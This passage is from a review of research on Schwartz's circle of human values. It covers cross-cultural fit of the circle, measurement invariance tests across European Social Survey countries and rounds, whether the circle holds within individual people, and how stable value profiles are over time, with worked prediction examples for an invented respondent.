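| Latin European and English-speaking countries, mixed | 54 | .000 | Good | .04 |
| European countries, other surveys | 35 | .094 | Good | −.03 |
| Nordic students | 36 | Not available | Good | −1.00 |
| English-speaking and Latin American countries, mostly SVS | 17 | .038 | Bad | .62 |
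| Eastern Europe, European Social Survey | 43 | .080 | Very bad | .11 |
| No clear profile | 36 | .092 | Very bad | .32 |

The top three clusters, which contain 151 of the 318 tables, fit both the model and the theory. In two of them, self-direction is misplaced between hedonism and stimulation, but these values are so close together that this means little.

In the bottom two clusters, the values clearly fail to form a circle and instead fall into two groups, with openness and self-enhancement in one and conservation and self-transcendence in the other. Averaging unlike samples doesn't explain this in the Eastern European cluster, because its samples resembled each other more closely than those in almost any other cluster. Region alone doesn't explain it either, because the cluster of other European surveys also includes many Eastern European samples and comes close to the right order.

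The model fits the cluster dominated by the SVS well, but all ten values fall within one half of the ring and even the most distant ones correlate .62, so a good fit alone does not show that the circle replicates. Steinmetz and colleagues suspect a general factor, possibly response style. At the other extreme, the Nordic students' correlation of −1.00 comes from data in which 27 of the 45 correlations were negative. Centering the scores would produce a pattern like this, so some of those samples may have been centered before the correlations were calculated.

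In the three clusters that fit, opposite values correlate between −.20 and .04. Steinmetz and colleagues had expected clearly negative correlations, because the theory says that opposite values conflict. They think response styles may have pushed the correlations up, but they don't consider the effect large enough to call the circle into question. Correlations this weak do limit prediction. Even at −.20, the strongest negative correlation in the three clusters, a person's score on one value explains only 4 percent of the variance in the opposite value, with measurement error already removed. Using that score to predict which of two people holds the opposite value more strongly would give the right answer 56 percent of the time.

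### A flatter ring in poorer countries

We can draw the ring's axes diagonally, so that one runs from personal values (openness and self-enhancement) to social values (conservation and self-transcendence), and the other from growth (openness and self-transcendence) to protection (conservation and self-enhancement). The less people differ along the growth–protection axis, the flatter the ring becomes. It turns into an ellipse and eventually into a line, with personal values clumped at one end and social values at the other.

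Strack and Dobewall (2012), in *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries*, measured how flat the circle gets. They used 98 national samples from the European Social Survey, covering 33 countries between 2002 and 2008, and divided the variance in the 21 items into a general tendency to give high or low ratings, the personal–social axis, the growth–protection axis and a remainder.

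| Source of variance | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| General tendency in rating | 12% (Belgium, 2006) | 32% (Turkey, 2008) |
| Personal–social axis | 10% (Turkey, 2008) | 29% (Slovakia, 2008) |
| Growth–protection axis | 2% (Turkey, 2008) | 22% (Austria, 2002) |

In nine samples, from Hungary, Romania, Slovakia, Turkey and Ukraine, the growth–protection axis explained less than 5 percent of the variance, about as much as a single item contributes. The share it explained correlated .76 with a development index that combined income, insecure employment, women's seats in parliament, broadband access and research jobs. The personal–social axis showed no such relationship.

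Strack and Dobewall conclude that the conflict between personal and social values is universal, but the conflict between growth and protection is not. Bilsky, Janik and Schwartz had analysed the same survey a year earlier and found an even stronger link with development, but concluded only that the circle "fits somewhat less well in less developed societies". The disagreement is partly about wording. For predicting values, "somewhat" is too mild for the nine flattest samples but fair for many of the others.

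The full ring predicted 4.4 for Anna's hidden self-enhancement score. If the growth–protection axis disappears, self-enhancement and openness fall at the same point, so the best estimate is her openness score, 3.8. The same answers therefore give predictions 0.6 of a point apart, depending on whether she comes from Austria or from a country where that axis is missing.

It's less clear why the ring flattens. One explanation is that people in poorer economies face fewer choices between growth and safety, and so have less reason to favor one over the other. Another is that the questionnaire works less well there. The more people in a sample tended to rate everything alike, the less variance the sample had on the growth–protection axis (a correlation of −.71), and people with less experience of surveys may make fewer distinctions between items.

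Schwartz and Cieciuch's later data offer some support for a measurement problem. Romania, Slovakia and Ukraine all passed their phi test on both dimensions, while Turkey failed on the vertical one, which largely corresponds to growth and protection. But their samples from these countries had average ages between 21 and 25, whereas the European Social Survey interviews the general population. A high phi also doesn't rule out flattening, because the coefficient ignores stretching and shrinking. A group whose map had the right pattern but a tenth of the normal height would still score 1. In their data, a country's score on the United Nations' Human Development Index also correlated .48 with its phi on the vertical dimension.

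### How much a person's country reveals

Nationality seems to be a poor substitute for the circle in predicting a person's values. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, compared how much values vary between countries with how much they vary among people in the same country. They used the SVS with students and teachers in 67 countries, the PVQ in 19 European countries and the World Values Survey in 62, with about 169,000 people in total. They found more agreement than disagreement about priorities across countries, and only conformity looked like a good candidate for a value that reflects a shared national culture.

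*Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) reports that a person's country explains on average only 2 to 12 percent of the differences between individuals' value scores. Predicting everyone's score from their country's average would therefore make our typical error only 1 to 6 percent smaller than using the world average. Someone's country predicts their score on a value about as well as their answer on one other value, which explained 7 percent on average in the European data.

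Nationality may reveal more about what people think a value involves. Hanel and colleagues point out that Turks rate equality as highly as other Europeans do but support gender equality less. In most other European countries, people who valued equality more also tended to support gender equality more, but in Turkey the relationship was slightly negative. A model that correctly predicted how much a Turkish respondent valued equality could therefore still be wrong about that person's support for gender equality.

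The agreement between countries creates a different problem for anyone testing a predictor, because a model can guess the extremes of a person's profile from what people in general value. In Schwartz and Cieciuch's 49 groups, the median centered score was 0.79 for caring and −1.40 for dominance over people, a gap of more than two points on a six-point scale. The groups' averages are not strictly comparable, but the pattern at the extremes is very stable. Wang and colleagues' Chinese respondents ranked societal security first instead of benevolence, but the two power values still came last. A model that had read nothing from Anna could put kindness near the top of her profile and power at the bottom, and it would usually be right without using anything about her or about the circle.

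### From an order to a score

A large survey can recover the order of the values around the circle even when that order is almost useless for predicting individuals. With 50,000 respondents, chance moves a correlation by only about .004, so a researcher can reliably distinguish a correlation of .32 from one of .30 and place the values accordingly. But the two correlations are almost equally useful for predicting one person's score.

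In the version of the cosine model that matched the European data, the circle accounted for 30 percent of the variance in scores. Adding the circle to a person's general level when predicting a hidden value raised the share of that value's variance explained from about 20 to 47 percent.

Suppose the circle accounted for only 3 percent of the variance, with error making up the difference. Neighbouring values would still correlate more than distant ones, the correlations would keep the same order, and a survey the size of Schwartz and Cieciuch's could still recover the circle. But the general level alone would explain 23.5 percent of the variance in the hidden value, and adding the circle would raise that only to 24.0 percent.

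## Whether answers from different countries can be compared

Two people in different countries may both answer "like me" to a question about tradition without caring about tradition equally. The translated question may be easier to agree with, or it may bring something else to mind. Either difference can spoil a prediction of somebody's answers that is based on answers from another country. Researchers check for such differences by testing for measurement invariance, which means that a questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in different groups.

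### An equation for one answer

The standard tests, which Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, review, start from a simple model of how an answer comes about:

answer = intercept + loading × value + error

- **Value** is how much the person really cares about the goal. Nobody observes it directly.
- **The intercept** is the answer we expect from a person whose value is zero, usually the average of some reference group. A question that is easy to agree with has a high intercept.
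- **The loading** is the number of points by which the answer rises when the value rises by one unit.
- **Error** is everything else that affects the answer.

Ordinary survey features can change these numbers. In the first round of the European Social Survey, two thirds of respondents answered the values questions aloud to an interviewer, while nearly all Finns and Swedes answered by post. People may admit to wanting power more readily on paper, which would raise the intercept. The loading can change if people are unsure what a question refers to. When Sommer and colleagues tested the new European scale, refugees in Germany were unsure which state the question about a strong state referred to. Their answers would then depend less on how much they value security.

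Researchers distinguish three levels of invariance, each of which includes the one before.

| Level | What must be the same in every country | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions measure which values | Nothing yet, though they know the questions group in the same way |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How strongly values go with one another, or with age or attitudes |
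| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Countries' average scores |

To test the levels, researchers fit one model to all the countries at once. They first let the loadings and intercepts vary by country, then force the loadings to be equal, then the intercepts too. Each restriction makes the model fit worse, and researchers often measure how much worse with the comparative fit index (CFI), which is 1 for a perfect fit. By convention, a model needs a CFI of at least .90, and a drop of more than .01 after a new restriction counts against that restriction.

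These tests can detect a difference between countries only if it affects some questions about a value more than others. If every security question were half a point easier to agree with in Spain, the model would show Spaniards valuing security more. If every loading were weaker there in the same proportion, it would show Spaniards differing less from one another. Passing the tests therefore doesn't rule out a national response style.

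### Seven values out of ten

*Bringing values back in* (Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz, 2008) tested the 21-item questionnaire on 39,596 people in 20 European Social Survey countries. In every country, at least two pairs of values were too closely related for the model to separate. Merging these pairs left five to eight distinct values, depending on the country. Of the 61 merged pairs, 59 were neighbours on the circle.

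For the joint analysis, Davidov and colleagues merged power with achievement, conformity with tradition, and universalism with benevolence, which left seven values. They also let four questions relate to a second value. The CFI was then .91 for both the configural model and the model with equal loadings, but it fell to .82 with equal intercepts. They concluded that Europeans probably understand the seven values in the same way, but that researchers should not compare averages across all 20 countries.

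The mergers fit the theory well, because neighbouring values should be the hardest to tell apart. But they also make some predictions too easy. If a questionnaire can't distinguish tradition from conformity, predicting a person's hidden tradition score from their conformity score is closer to measuring the same thing twice than to extrapolating. A test using these 21 questions would have to hide both values together.

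The case for merging values isn't conclusive. When Schwartz mapped the same data by multidimensional scaling, he could separate all ten values in 15 of the 20 countries. Davidov and colleagues suggest that the two methods give different results because scaling uses the differences between questions, while their own method uses what questions have in common and is weakened by having only two questions for most values.

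They also tested whether each pair of the seven values is related equally strongly in every country. When they forced these relationships to be equal, the CFI was .88, and they rejected the model. Schwartz's theory allows the relationships to differ in strength between countries, but the cosine rule relies on the distances between values. A better questionnaire would not make those distances equal across countries if people's values really are related differently.

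A weaker standard, called partial invariance, requires only two questions per value to match across countries. Davidov and colleagues applied it to Denmark and Spain. They let five intercepts differ between the countries, obtained an acceptable fit, and estimated that Spaniards rated security 0.91 points higher than Danes did, while Danes rated hedonism 0.40 points higher than Spaniards did. Those gaps are large on a six-point scale, but the estimates assume that the matching questions are unbiased, and two questions can also match because both are biased in the same way.

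Longer questionnaires do better by this standard. Cieciuch and Davidov (2012), in *A comparison of the invariance properties of the PVQ-40 and the PVQ-21*, gave the 40-item version to 602 young people, mostly students, in each of Germany and Poland. All of the ten values except stimulation reached partial scalar invariance. When they kept only the 21 questions closest to the European Social Survey's, seven did. They attribute this to the longer version's extra questions, which give more chances of finding two that match. That makes the longer version more useful for comparing averages, but a value can pass even if most of its questions don't match between countries.

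### Allowing small differences

Exact tests require the loadings or intercepts to be identical across countries, which is a strict requirement for translated questions. Approximate tests allow small differences. The researcher assumes that the differences between countries follow a bell curve centred on zero, and chooses its variance in advance. With a variance of 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.1, so about 95 percent of the differences should be smaller than 0.2. For an intercept, that means 0.2 of a point on the answer scale.

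Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014) tried both methods on the same data in *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*. They used answers from 3,011 people in eight countries to an early version of the 57-item questionnaire, and dropped nine weak questions. Exact tests had supported at least partial scalar invariance for ten of the 19 values in most of the countries. Seven values had failed these tests in all eight countries: achievement, face, tradition, humility, dependability and both kinds of conformity. Anna rates two of those seven, tradition and obedience to rules (a kind of conformity), among her highest.

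In the approximate test, 16 values passed with an allowed variance of 0.01. Stimulation, achievement and humility failed, so the researchers doubled the limit to 0.02, and they passed. Cieciuch and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how much variance is too much. If researchers can raise the limit after a failure, a pass is weaker evidence that answers from different countries can be compared.

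A value can also pass overall when some of its questions fall outside the limit. For example, independence of thought passed, although the intercept of its question about being creative differed by more than expected in Finland and Poland. This matters more for predicting the answer to that question than for averaging several questions.

The method gave more mixed results on a much larger dataset. *Testing for Approximate Measurement Invariance of Human Values* (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, 2018) applied it to 274,447 people from the 15 countries that took part in all of the first six rounds of the European Social Survey. Openness to change and self-enhancement were approximately invariant in almost every round, but self-transcendence and conservation were invariant only across some of the countries. Two of the three scores used earlier to predict Anna's self-enhancement came from these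 two less comparable groups of values.

### Forty-nine groups and eleven survey rounds

Schwartz and Cieciuch returned to the exact test for the PVQ-RR and their 49 cultural groups. They tested each of the four broad groups of values separately and obtained these CFI values:

| Values tested | Configural | Metric | Scalar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | .953 | .947 | .877 |
| Openness to change | .941 | .930 | .823 |
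| Conservation | .940 | .933 | .865 |
| Self-enhancement | .941 | .923 | .803 |
| Self-enhancement, adjusted | .963 | .942 | .820 |

The first three groups of values passed the configural and metric tests, though the CFI for openness fell by .011 at the metric step, just over the limit of .01. None came close to scalar invariance, as requiring equal intercepts lowered the CFI by between .068 and .122, roughly seven to twelve times the limit. Schwartz and Cieciuch had expected this, because scalar invariance is rare when so many countries are compared. They suggest that smaller sets of countries might pass, but did not test any.

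Self-enhancement failed even the configural test because of a second measure of misfit. Schwartz and Cieciuch improved the fit by allowing for extra similarity between answers to two achievement questions, about having ambitions and being successful, and between answers to two questions about money. The model then nearly passed the metric test. The original model fitted better in more developed countries, with a correlation of .55 between its CFI and the Human Development Index. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that in countries where people face scarcity, they have less reason to distinguish success, wealth and control over others. In those countries, a predictor that treats the three as separate goals may be making distinctions that respondents don't make.

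Each model covered only one part of the circle, so these results don't show whether values from different parts are related equally strongly in every country. We would need to know this to use how much Anna values tradition to predict how much she values stimulation.

Answers from the same country can also become less comparable over time. *Measurement invariance of human values across time and countries* covers 261 national samples and 374,565 people from the first eleven rounds of the European Social Survey, collected between 2002 and 2024. When the researchers pooled the years, they could compare relationships between values and patterns of averages across countries, a more favourable result than in 2008. But when they treated each country and round as a separate sample, the results were not always comparable. Only 17 of the 35 countries that took part more than once had metric invariance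 over time. The model's fit also worsened over the years, and the basic structure of the values changed. A rule fitted to a country's answers in 2004 may therefore need refitting before it is used there today.

The new 20-item European scale will make these checks harder because it has two questions for achievement but only one for each of the other 18 values. With a single question, a researcher cannot tell whether people have come to care more about the value or the question has become easier to agree with. Sommer and colleagues expected to test the scale's invariance once the data from the 2025–26 round were available.

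### Moving a rule from one country to another

An invented example shows how unequal intercepts and loadings affect predictions. A researcher in country A wants to predict people's security scores from their tradition scores. Each underlying value has a standard deviation of 1, and the two values correlate .625. Both scores have an intercept of 4, a loading of 0.8 and an error variance of 0.36, so each score has a variance of 0.8² + 0.36 = 1. The covariance between the scores is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.4, which gives this rule:

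predicted security = 4 + 0.4 × (tradition − 4)

The predicted security score is 4.4 for someone who scores 5 on tradition and 3.6 for someone who scores 3. The average squared error is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, compared with 1.00 for always guessing the country's average.

One of the two security questions has a higher intercept in country B, meaning that it is easier to agree with, by 0.8 points. Everyone's security score is therefore 0.4 higher than it would be in A. People who score 5 on tradition now average 4.8 on security, but the rule still predicts 4.4. At every tradition score, the prediction is 0.4 too low on average. This raises the average squared miss from 0.84 to 0.84 + 0.4² = 1.00, which is what the researcher would get by guessing B's average security score for everyone.

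The researcher can easily correct this with local data by raising the constant in the rule by 0.4, which returns the average squared miss to 0.84. Security scores from 100 people in B would be enough to estimate the correction with a standard error of about 0.1.

The correction would work equally well if the questions were identical but people in B really valued security more. With a loading of 0.8, a real difference of half a unit also raises the scores by 0.4. So someone can refit the rule to predict answers without knowing why the scores are higher, but they need to know why before concluding that people in B care more about security.

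Now suppose the intercept in B is 4, as in A, but the loading of the security score is only 0.4. The security scores vary as much as before because they contain more error. The correct slope is 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.2, half the slope the rule uses. People who score 5 on tradition average 4.2 on security instead of the predicted 4.4, and people who score 3 average 3.8 instead of 3.6.

The rule's predictions are too extreme but right on average, so comparing the average prediction with the average answer would not reveal the problem. The average squared miss is again 1.00. Refitting lowers it only to 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, because the security answers in B contain less information about the value. Refitting also takes more data, because several hundred people must answer both sets of questions before the researcher can reliably tell a slope of 0.2 from one of 0.4.

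| Where the rule is used | Average squared miss with A's rule | After refitting | Pairs of people ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 0.84 | 0.84 | 63% |
| Country B, intercept 0.4 higher | 1.00 | 0.84 | 63% |
| Country B, loading halved | 1.00 | 0.96 | 56% |

The rule loses its whole advantage in both failures only because of the numbers chosen here. With an intercept difference of 0.2, it would have lost a quarter of that advantage. The second failure could also have a different cause, because the last row would be exactly the same if the questions worked equally well in both countries but the values themselves correlated half as strongly in B. Davidov and colleagues found this kind of difference in Europe when they tested whether values are related equally strongly everywhere.

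A higher intercept doesn't affect comparisons between people in the same country. It adds 0.4 to everyone's security score in B, so the gap between any two people stays the same and the rule ranks them as accurately as before. With the weaker loading, the rule still puts people in the same order, but that order is right less often.

Comparing one person's values with each other is less safe. In B, the higher intercept can make security score higher than tradition for someone who cares about both equally. Centering doesn't solve this, because it fully removes a difference only if the difference affects all the values equally. If the questionnaire measures ten values and only security has a higher intercept, a person's average rises by 0.04, so the centered security score is still 0.36 too high and each of the other nine is 0.04 too low.

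Schwartz and Cieciuch seem too optimistic when they write that metric invariance is enough to compare hierarchies of values across cultures. A hierarchy compares answers to different questions, so it depends on the questions' intercepts. Wang and colleagues' Chinese respondents may have ranked societal security first because they value it most, or partly because the Chinese questions about it are easy to agree with. Equal loadings don't show which explanation is right.

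### Whether the tests are too strict

Some researchers doubt that failed tests show much about how people understand the questions. The political scientist Christian Welzel has made this objection for years, mainly about World Values Survey indices of support for personal freedom. In *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, Rudnev (2016) describes trying to test one such index with a colleague and finding so much non-invariance that his models produced no solution. Welzel and the political scientist Ronald Inglehart thought such tests made no sense, but Rudnev disagreed.

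Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Invariance?*, argue that much of the problem is arithmetic. When a country's average is close to either end of the answer scale, its answers have little room to vary, so the relationships between questions change even if everyone understands the questions in the same way. On a scale from 1 to 6, answers with an average of m have a variance of at most (m − 1)(6 − m), so the largest possible standard deviation is 2.5 points when the average is 3.5 but only 1.5 when it is 5.5. Welzel and colleagues also report that non-invariance did not affect how their measures related to other variables across cultures.

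Critics have challenged both arguments. In *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, Fischer and colleagues accept that the standard test can mislead when the data violate its assumptions. But they use simulations, World Values Survey data and earlier research on response styles to show that an expected relationship can result from bias.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues argue in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that several of Welzel's key arguments are conceptually and statistically wrong, including his view of what a value score is. In the equation at the start of this section, the value causes the answers, so answers about the same value should rise and fall together. Methodologists call this a reflective measure. Welzel treats values as formative, which means that the answers make up the value, much as the prices of bread and rent make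 up a cost-of-living index. Those prices need not rise together, so in his view weak or uneven relationships between the answers are not a defect.

Schwartz's theory fits the reflective view better, because it treats values as the motives behind people's answers. The formative view is partly right too, since wealth and authority both count as power. But even a formative score can relate to other values differently in different countries, so adopting that view doesn't make a prediction rule from one country work in another.

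Welzel and colleagues answered both groups in *Against the Mainstream* and offered a mathematical proof that differences in group averages on scales with fixed ends produce non-invariance. The arithmetic is hard to dispute and explains why the relationships between answers differ, but those differences can still make predictions wrong. If nearly everyone in country B chooses one of the top two answers about security, a rule from country A can make predictions that are too extreme, even if people in both countries understand the questions perfectly. The researcher can check for this by testing the rule on people in B whose answers are known.

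*The mismeasure of culture* traces the tests to concerns about fairness in high-stakes decisions about individuals, such as selecting applicants, and argues that their assumptions are usually irrelevant to comparisons between societies. That may justify relaxing the tests when comparing national averages, but predicting one person's values is much closer to their original purpose. With the weaker loading in country B, the average prediction was exactly right, but the rule still predicted security scores that were too high for people who scored high on tradition and too low for people who scored low.

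## Whether the circle holds within one person

The studies described so far compare people with one another. They show, for example, that people who rank stimulation higher than others do tend to rank security lower. But a pattern can hold across people without appearing in any one person's ratings. Four invented people show how:

| | Conservation | Self-transcendence | Openness | Self-enhancement |
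|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 5.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Carla | 4.5 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| Dina | 5.0 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Emil | 5.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 3.5 |

Across these four people, the correlations fit the circle perfectly. Conservation and openness correlate −1, as do self-transcendence and self-enhancement, and neighbouring groups of values correlate 0. Yet all four people give their two highest ratings to conservation and openness, which are supposed to conflict. A correlation depends only on how each person's ratings compare with the average for each value, so it isn't affected by how high that average is.

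The rule that predicted Anna's self-enhancement adds conservation to openness and subtracts self-transcendence. For Ben this gives 7.0, which is off the scale, but his actual score is 3.0. The rule becomes exact if we first subtract from each score the group's average for that value. It then correctly predicts that Ben is average on self-enhancement, because he is average on self-transcendence and his high conservation and low openness cancel out.

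Real ratings show a milder version of this problem. Borg and Bardi report averages for the 2012 European survey in which security scores 4.8 and self-direction 4.7 on the six-point scale, although the two values are on opposite sides of the circle. Stimulation, which is next to self-direction, scores 3.7. A predictor that inferred a low rating for security from a high rating for self-direction would be wrong about the average European.

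The correction raises Anna's predicted self-enhancement only slightly, from 4.4 to about 4.5. The European averages are 4.45 for conservation, 4.92 for self-transcendence, 4.16 for openness and 3.76 for self-enhancement. Anna is 0.75 above average on conservation, 0.32 below on self-transcendence and 0.36 below on openness, so the rule puts her self-enhancement 0.71 above average. The correction is small because the averages for the four broad groups happen to follow the ring fairly well. It matters more for single values, whose averages follow the ring less closely.

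### Fitting the curve to a single profile

The psychologists Gollan and Witte tested the circle on individual adults in 2014. *Examining the consistency and coherence of values in young children* (Collins, Lee and colleagues, 2017) describes the method. The researcher draws up ten ideal profiles, one for each value. In the profile for benevolence, benevolence scores 1.00, its two neighbours 0.81 and the next two 0.31, and the scores keep falling to −1.00 for achievement, which is directly opposite on the circle. The researcher then correlates a person's ranking of the values with each profile and keeps the highest correlation. As a rule of thumb, people whose highest correlation is below .50 fit the circle poorly.

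Among Gollan and Witte's adults, the best of each person's ten correlations averaged .61. Taking the best of ten inflates the average, and Collins and colleagues cite an average of .49 even for random profiles.

To estimate what the .50 cut-off means, we can fit the best cosine curve to each profile. If people's ten scores were random, about 37 percent would still pass. About 79 percent would pass if everyone's true values followed the curve exactly and people's positions on the circle's two axes followed bell curves. This assumes the split between general level, circle and error that reproduced the European correlations. The other 21 percent would fail only because measurement error hid their pattern, which happens most easily to people with weak preferences.

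The actual figure for Europe is between these two and closer to the second. Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke (2020), in *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*, applied a similar test to two rounds of the European Social Survey. In the 2012 round, 34.7 percent of 53,441 people fitted none of the ideal profiles, and in the next round, 30.1 percent of 38,974 people fitted none. Witte and colleagues describe these people's preferences as diffuse and unsystematic, but measurement error alone could explain more than half of these cases.

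The share of people who fitted poorly ranged from 18.7 percent in Sweden to 54.0 percent in Israel. In Hungary, it was 50 percent in one round and 53 percent in the other. Hungary's nearly flat ring can't be the whole explanation, because Slovakia's is just as flat and only 30 percent fitted poorly there. In Israel and Hungary, the share who did fit was not far above the 37 percent expected from random scores.

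People can also pass this test by having ordinary preferences. Average European ratings correlate .69 with the ideal profile for benevolence, so someone who answered like the average European would pass comfortably. In Finland, 57 percent of respondents in the later round best matched the profile for universalism or benevolence, while no more than 1.9 percent of respondents in any country best matched the profile for power.

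Witte and colleagues raise a related objection to treating a country's average values as those of a typical person there. If half the people ranked tradition first and the other half ranked stimulation first, the average could be a nearly flat profile that matched nobody.

### Putting people and values on one map

Unfolding takes a different approach, placing people and values on the same map. The researcher first turns ratings into dissimilarities by subtracting them from a constant. If the constant is 6, the top of the scale, a rating of 6 becomes a dissimilarity of 0 and a rating of 1 becomes 5. A computer program then looks for positions that make this sum as small as possible:

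misfit = sum of (dissimilarity − b × distance)²

The sum covers every pairing of a person with a value, and b only adjusts the scale of the map. Each person should end up close to the values they rate highly and far from those they rate low. The method does not assume that the values form a circle. If they do form one in the right order, people who rate one value highly tend to rate its neighbours highly and the opposite values low.

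Borg, Bardi and Schwartz applied unfolding to centered ratings from five samples of 69 to 2,261 people in Britain, the United States and Iran. The values formed a ring in roughly the expected order in every sample, and the researchers concluded that the map represented most individuals well.

But the misfit depends heavily on the constant. Suppose someone uses each rating from 1 to 6 once, and the program places all six values at the same distance from that person. The map then contains no information about their preferences. With a constant of 6, the dissimilarities run from 0 to 5 and the normalised misfit is .56, which is very poor. With a constant of 100, the dissimilarities run from 94 to 99, so they are nearly equal, and the same map has a misfit of only .02.

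Borg and Bardi warn in a footnote that a very large constant brings the misfit to zero for any ratings, producing a trivial map with the values in a circle and everyone bunched in the middle. The top of the scale is a natural constant for raw ratings, but centered ratings have no equally clear choice. In the earlier analysis, the researchers subtracted the centered ratings from the highest observed rating. If that was the highest raw rating, 6 on the PVQ, the constant was several points larger than necessary and made the fit look better than it was.

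The later analysis of the raw ratings is more convincing because it used the top of the scale. In three dimensions, the values again formed a ring in all five samples, with the four broad groups in the right places. The ring was almost flat, with at most 6 percent of the variation in the values' positions outside its plane. In the smallest sample, 69 British students, its shape also closely matched the ring from the centered ratings (a correlation of .964).

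A map can fit people's ratings well without showing the circle. A two-dimensional map of the same 69 students' raw ratings had a misfit of .170, which passed the significance test, but the circle did not appear on it at all. Such tests usually compare the misfit with results from shuffled ratings. Shuffling each person's ratings also removes preferences that most people share, such as ranking benevolence above power. A map of the real ratings can therefore fit better than maps of shuffled ratings just because people agree about what matters most.

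Europeans' raw ratings average close to 5 for both security and self-direction. That is hard to reconcile with Borg, Bardi and Schwartz's argument, cited by Collins and colleagues, that adults are very unlikely to give high importance to opposing values, though the argument may hold for relative importance. *Are We All the Same?* (Chheda, 2026) used a different questionnaire and found a group of "broadly motivated" employees who rated many work values highly. A habit of giving high ratings may explain part of this. But the circle offers little help with anyone who does care about almost everything, because their ratings have no single clear peak.

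### General values and values in action

Schwartz explains the circle by the conflicts a person feels when acting, but most of the evidence comes from what people say they value in general. *Between‐ and within‐person structures of value traits and value states* (Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle, 2021) separates four patterns that researchers often treat as one. The table illustrates each pattern with a question about stimulation and security.

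| | Across people | Within one person |
|---|---|---|
| General values | Do people who value stimulation more than others do value security less? | Does a person who rates stimulation highly rate security lower? |
| Values in daily action | Do people whose actions serve stimulation more often than other people's serve security less often? | When someone's action serves stimulation more than usual, does it serve security less than usual? |

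Skimina and colleagues studied three overlapping samples of 449, 293 and 218 adults, with an average age of 24. Three times, five to seven weeks apart, participants filled in the PVQ-RR and then reported for a week how important different values were in what they were doing. All four patterns were stable over time, but each matched the circle only partly. Skimina and colleagues argue that the fourth, values in action within one person, is the truest test of the theory.

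Predicting a withheld questionnaire score depends instead on the two patterns for general values. The pattern across people is enough to find the rule that works best on average, as the example of Ben and Carla showed. But we can only tell from Anna's own ratings whether they follow the curve closely enough to trust the rule for her. If her nine visible scores jump up and down around the ring, we should be less confident in the rule's prediction for the tenth.

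The patterns for daily action matter more for predicting what Anna will do at a particular moment. In *Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states*, an earlier study of 13,873 actions by 374 people, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues found the circle in freely chosen actions but not in the rest. The values that mattered most in people's actions also differed substantially from those they rated highest in general.

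### Children and adolescents

Collins and colleagues tested 329 Australian children aged 5 to 12. The children watched short animations about different values and chose the ones most and least like themselves. Older children generally fitted the circle better, though the improvement was not steady from year to year. Among five-year-olds, 53 percent had a best correlation with the circle above .50, compared with 80 percent of twelve-year-olds, but there were only 30 children at each of these ages.

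Daniel, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *Value incoherence precedes value change*, tested whether a poor fit also predicts how much a young person's values will change. They combined 13 samples, totalling 7,126 children and adolescents in Australia, Israel, Italy, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland, who completed between two and six surveys each. They used unfolding to calculate each participant's misfit score from the first survey. For example, a child who cared greatly about achievement but not at all about power would have a high score, because those values are next to each other on the circle.

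Daniel and colleagues calculated the misfit in two ways, using a map based on the child's own sample and using Schwartz's theoretical circle. They also measured change in two ways, as the difference between the first two surveys and as the trend over at least three. For each measure of change, they looked at the largest change in any value and how much the changes varied across the ten values.

Children who fitted worse at the start changed more later. Of the 88 correlations within samples, 80 were positive and statistically significant. The pooled correlations ranged from .29 to .40 for misfit with the sample's own map and from .15 to .20 for misfit with the theoretical circle. The relationship varied little with age.

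These effects are modest. At a correlation of .40, the misfit score explains 16 percent of the differences in how much children change, and a guess based on it about which of two children will change more would be right 63 percent of the time. At .15, the figures are 2 percent and 55 percent.

Daniel and colleagues suggest that incoherent values create tension, which young people may resolve by changing their values. Careless answers could produce the same correlation. A child who clicks at random in the first survey will have an incoherent profile and will probably answer differently next time, even if the child's values stay the same. The effect was larger for the difference between two surveys than for the longer trend. This fits the careless-answer explanation, because one careless survey distorts a simple difference more than a trend. But not all of the samples had a third survey, so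 the two results cover different groups of children.

Under either explanation, a young person who fits the circle poorly is harder to predict from it, and their current answers are a weaker guide to what they will say next year. The stronger results for the sample's own map suggest judging a child's fit against others of the same age and country rather than against the theoretical circle.

### How long a value profile lasts

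Adults' values are more stable. Bardi, Lee and colleagues review earlier studies in *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change* and report that people's scores on the same value correlate about .90 when measured a month apart and about .60 when measured two years apart. Measurement error already lowers the one-month correlation, so much of the drop to .60 probably reflects real change.

In the best case, the prediction from a person's nine other values correlated .68 with the hidden rating, so the circle is at most about as informative as the person's own answer to the same questions two years earlier.

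Bardi and colleagues then surveyed four groups twice to see which values change together. Among the school pupils and university students, the correlations between the two surveys ranged from .48 to .76, depending on the value. The correlations were lower, from .26 to .58, among Australian adults aged 18 to 67, who took a forced-choice questionnaire two years apart. For the least stable value in that group, whichever of two adults scored higher in the first survey would also score higher in the second only 58 percent of the time.

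Bardi and colleagues calculated how much each value had changed for each person and mapped the changes. They made one map without constraints and another that kept the four broad groups of values in their theoretical places. If changes follow the circle, the second map should fit the data almost as well as the first.

| Participants | Time between surveys | Misfit of free map | Misfit with groups in place |
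|---|---|---|---|
| 811 school pupils in and near Germany | 9 months | .068 | .074 |
| 129 British students | 1 year | .17 | .19 |
| 119 British students | 3 months | .15 | .23 |
| 135 Australian adults | 2 years | .09 | .12 |

The misfit barely rose in the largest sample and rose most among the students surveyed three months apart. When a value became more important to people, its neighbours tended to become slightly more important and the opposite values less important. There were exceptions, though. Among the same students, for example, those who came to value stimulation more tended to value hedonism less (a correlation of −.26), although the two are neighbours.

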